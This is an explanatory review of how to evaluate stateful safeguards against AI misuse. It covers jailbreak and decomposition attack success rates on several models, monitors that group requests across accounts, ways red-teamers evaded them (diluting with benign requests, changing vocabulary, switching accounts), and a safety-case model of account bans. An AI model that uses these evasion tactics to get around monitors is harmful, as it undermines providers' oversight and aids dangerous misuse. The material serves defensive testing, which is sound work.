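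*GreyZone* (2026), a study of attacks on applications built around AI agents, explains why a test should cover complete attack episodes. In one of its cases, an automated attacker met a refusal, changed its approach and later obtained the confidential information. A test that scored each request separately would have counted the refusal as a success for the defense. Counting any cooperative answer as a successful attack would be the opposite mistake, so testers need a definition of a successful attack that they can check.

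### What to measure

A rule that flags an account after 19 refusals in total would flag the account with 240 refusals after about 24 requests, because the service refused 80% of that account's requests.

| Measure | What to count | In the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attempts before detection | Requests the attacker sends, over all accounts, before the first alarm | About 24 |
| What the attacker holds at detection | Forbidden answers, finished pieces of a task, or knowledge of the boundary | About five dull answers and at most 17 bits |
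| False alarms per week | Honest customers flagged in an ordinary week | Unknown without a test on real traffic |
| Cost of a replacement account | Time and money needed for a new account that works as well as the old one | Unknown until someone tries to get one |

The same number of attempts before detection can be harmless in one campaign and disastrous in another. For example, an alarm after five answers comes too late if one of them contained what the attacker wanted. A weekly count of false alarms is more useful than a rate per request, because the provider can compare it with how many cases its reviewers can handle. Estimates of the time and money an attacker needs to replace an account should include identity checks and any period in which the service trusts new accounts less.

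### The benchmark for covert misuse

Brown and colleagues built their 2025 benchmark, Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, to measure what an attacker gains from a guarded model. This requires questions that the attacker's own model can't answer and that the guarded model doesn't answer freely. Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of the questions in WMDP, a leading earlier set, without refusing, so those questions don't test their safeguards.

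The researchers selected their questions in four steps:

1. GPT-4.1 rewrote WMDP questions into more harmful ones. This gave 4,800 candidates, although an appendix to the paper counts 7,500.
2. Three capable models answered the candidates. The researchers kept the 4,042 on which all three agreed, treating agreement as a sign that the answer was correct.
3. They kept the 1,227 that a safety-trained Claude model refused.
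4. They kept those that weaker, unguarded models got wrong in at least four of five runs, which left 50 biology questions.

They also made 15 cybersecurity questions, on which attackers gained less.

#### Attacks

The comparison covered direct questions, four jailbreak methods and two versions of a decomposition attack run by a weak model. The table shows the share of biology questions that the best method of each type got right.

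| Guarded model | Direct question | Best jailbreak | Best decomposition attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |

The jailbreaks on GPT-5 got fewer questions right than guessing would (about 25%), mostly because the model kept refusing. Splitting the questions worked far better on GPT-5.

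The gain depends on the attacker's own model. The attacker in the table used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that does little better than guessing on these questions. When the researchers gave the attacker the much larger Qwen3-235B, it answered 73% of the questions correctly both with and without help from GPT-5. These 50 questions therefore become less useful for measuring the gain as freely available models improve, and the benchmark needs new, harder ones.

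#### Defenses

Brown and colleagues then tested whether a detector could recognize an attacker from an account's history of 10 to 400 requests. The simplest method gives a classifier the most recent requests. An attacker can defeat it by sending enough harmless requests to push the suspicious ones out of the classifier's input.

Their own defense keeps a buffer of up to 30 requests with the highest individual risk scores, however old they are. A language model uses this buffer to classify the user as harmful or harmless. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, the AUC (the chance that a harmful case scores above a harmless one) rose from 0.71 for single requests to 0.86 for users. With a smaller classifier trained on examples of the attacks, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79.

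Even with the buffer, most alarms were wrong. When one request in 1,000 was harmful and the detector caught 90% of attacks, 13.9% of the buffer's alarms were correct, compared with 0.3% for single-request checks. The paper labels the share of wrong alarms "FPR", which normally means false-positive rate. The two can be very different, as in the earlier example with 118 flagged accounts.

The buffer helps against dilution, since its share of correct alarms stayed between 13% and 19% even when only one request in 4,000 was harmful. But the test assumes the provider can trace all of an attacker's requests to one account. The simulated honest users also sent pieces of WMDP questions, so the test doesn't show how many alarms ordinary customers would cause.

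### A 2026 test with many accounts

In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, four of the same researchers dropped the assumption that an attacker uses only one account. They simulated an attacker who spreads a hacking task over many accounts, and hid the attack among ordinary conversations with coding agents and web assistants. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests.

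The table compares their monitor, which groups related conversations from all accounts, with one that reads each conversation separately.

| Benign conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Benign conversations refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | All accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | All accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |
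| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |

Grouping clearly helped, but at a false positive rate of 1.47%, a service with 10 million benign conversations a day would wrongly refuse 147,000 of them. Attacks made up about 1% of the conversations even in the harder test, and their share on a real service is probably far smaller.

The researchers also counted how many harmful steps the attacker took before detection. At a more sensitive setting, with 100 benign conversations for each attack conversation, the 99th percentile was 25.4 steps for their monitor and 37.2 for the other. They scored a missed campaign by its full length, so a missed campaign of five steps gets the same score as one caught at the fifth step. Their monitor missed 15% of campaigns at this setting, so its 99th percentile may mostly reflect how long the missed campaigns lasted. Reporting missed campaigns separately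 would be clearer.

Six red-teamers then attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months, making over 100,000 attacks in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user IDs. They could see its risk scores and how it grouped their requests. They found that changing their vocabulary could split one attack into several groups and delay its review. They also found that ambiguous requests stayed in the monitor's memory too long and caused false alarms. The researchers changed the design to reduce both problems.

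In the same exercise, the monitor also flagged ordinary jailbreak attempts more often as related activity built up in other sessions, because attackers reused variations of the same attack after switching user IDs. A longer history within a single conversation helped only at first.

This test measures detection, but not how much a ban would hinder the attacker. It also included no honest users who needed the same things as the attacker. When such users were present, Sun and colleagues' version of this monitor blocked nothing.

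### Common errors

Mistakes in test design usually make a detector look better than it is. Each mistake leaves a sign readers can look for.

| Error | How it shows |
| --- | --- |
| The attacks never change | Detection collapses when the attacker can retry |
| The benign data is shuffled | False alarms far exceed the target in later weeks of real traffic |
| Someone tuned the threshold on the test data | Results worsen on new data with the threshold frozen |
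| Attackers make up too much of the traffic | Detection falls as their share becomes realistic |
| Attack and benign requests differ in format | Near-perfect scores disappear when the format is the same |
| Related samples count as independent | Very small error margins come from only a few weeks or types of attack |

Sun and colleagues give the clearest example of a static attack. In a setting that favored the defenses, a classifier based on words and letter patterns held attack success to 8.75%, and a system that matched requests to known pieces held it to zero. When the attacker could retry each piece once, both figures rose to almost 99%. The researchers recommend that anyone who claims that a stateful defense works report how it groups requests, why those groups should match the people who share the answers, and what happens after a block. The report should also cover the cost of retries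 and new accounts.

Khilar found that shuffling benign data between weeks hides the coordination among honest users, so a test should use whole weeks in their original order.

A threshold tuned on the test data can still show the best result a defense could have achieved. Sun and colleagues tuned thresholds this way on their 11 unfamiliar task families after the main test. Even the best threshold that blocked no more than 1% of matched requests left attack success at 96.3%, so poorly chosen thresholds weren't the main reason the defenses had failed.

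They also found a flaw in their data. Every matched request began with the same 162 characters, which the attack requests lacked. The classifier based on words and letter patterns separated the two groups almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9999. Without those characters, its AUC was 0.49, no better than chance.

If a monitor raises no false alarms in *n* independent trials, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. Khilar's monitor raised none in 960 samples of traffic, but the samples came from only 24 weeks, and samples from the same week may not be independent. If each week counts as one trial, the limit is about 12%, compared with about 0.3% if all 960 samples were independent.

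### Account bans in a safety case

Test results alone don't show whether a service is safe enough to launch. Clymer and colleagues describe a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level, for a hypothetical developer that bans accounts.

They test bans separately from the other safeguards. According to the AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, testing everything at once is often impractical. Constant bans would leave red-teamers less time to look for jailbreaks and make the results more erratic. The procedure has three parts:

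1. In the main test, red-teamers try to get a set of harmful requests answered, and the developer records how long each answer takes. It doesn't ban anyone, but tells the testers when it would have.
2. In a separate test, another team measures how long it takes to replace a banned account. Experts adjust the result for illegal methods that the testers can't use.
3. The developer adds the replacement time to the main result for every ban.

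The total is *E*(*r*), the time an attacker spends evading safeguards to get *r* requests answered. If the attacker can use *Q* answers a day and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after *t* days, then

*p*(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) with safeguards = *p*(*r*/*Q*) without safeguards

An attacker therefore needs the original time plus the evasion time to have the same chance of success. The developer combines this with estimates of how many people will try each year and how long each will persist to get the expected number of successes, then multiplies by the harm per success to get the risk. The model's contribution to that risk, called uplift, is the difference between this risk and the risk in a world without the model.

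#### A worked example

All the figures below are assumptions, and a working day has eight hours.

- Each year 100 people try. Of these, 60 give up after 30 days of work, 30 after 60 days and ten after 120 days.
- Anyone who finishes the work has a 10% chance of success, and anyone who gives up earlier has none.
- The work takes 150 days without AI and 20 days with an unguarded model.
- Finding a working jailbreak takes four more days and causes 800 refusals.

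Four days is close to the 30 hours one red-teamer reported for the only high-risk discovery in Cunningham and colleagues' final system. Banning an account after 20 refusals would cause 40 bans during the search, and banning after 100 would cause eight.

| Situation | Days needed | People who persist long enough | Expected successes a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI model | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| Model without safeguards | 20 | 100 | 10 |
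| Safeguards but no bans | 24 | 100 | 10 |
| Ban after 100 refusals, four hours to replace an account | 28 | 100 | 10 |
| Ban after 20 refusals, 15 minutes to replace an account | 25 | 100 | 10 |
| Ban after 20 refusals, four hours to replace an account | 44 | 40 | 4 |
| Ban after 20 refusals, two days to replace an account | 104 | 10 | 1 |

In this example, bans reduce the number of successes only if the service detects attackers early and makes accounts slow to replace. The jumps in the table come from sorting people into three groups, and a real estimate would use a smooth distribution.

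Published evidence suggests that both the search and the replacement can be quick. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, reports that the speaker's team needed about 30 minutes to jailbreak some providers' latest models and five hours for others. Either time would add less than a day to a 20-day project, although a novice would probably need longer. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI considers account bans weak for now. An attacker who buys 40 accounts in advance also avoids most of the delay, so the ban test should let testers do the same.

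#### When one jailbreak serves everyone

The example assumes that each person has to find a jailbreak alone. If the first person to find one publishes it, the others avoid both the search and the bans. The work then takes about 20 days again, and the expected number of successes returns to ten until the provider fixes the weakness.

Clymer and colleagues want testing to continue after launch, for example through rewards for people who report jailbreaks. They also simulated a sudden failure of all the safeguards. With their example figures, the risk took three months to pass the acceptable level, because attackers still needed time to do the work. A developer that repaired its safeguards or restricted access within one month would therefore act in time.

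They acknowledge that the estimate is very uncertain and that a developer has to choose cautious figures to offset some false assumptions in their model. One of these assumptions is that the AI affects risk only by saving attackers time. The method also works poorly when an attacker can do serious harm within days or with only a few answers, because the developer would have no time to respond.
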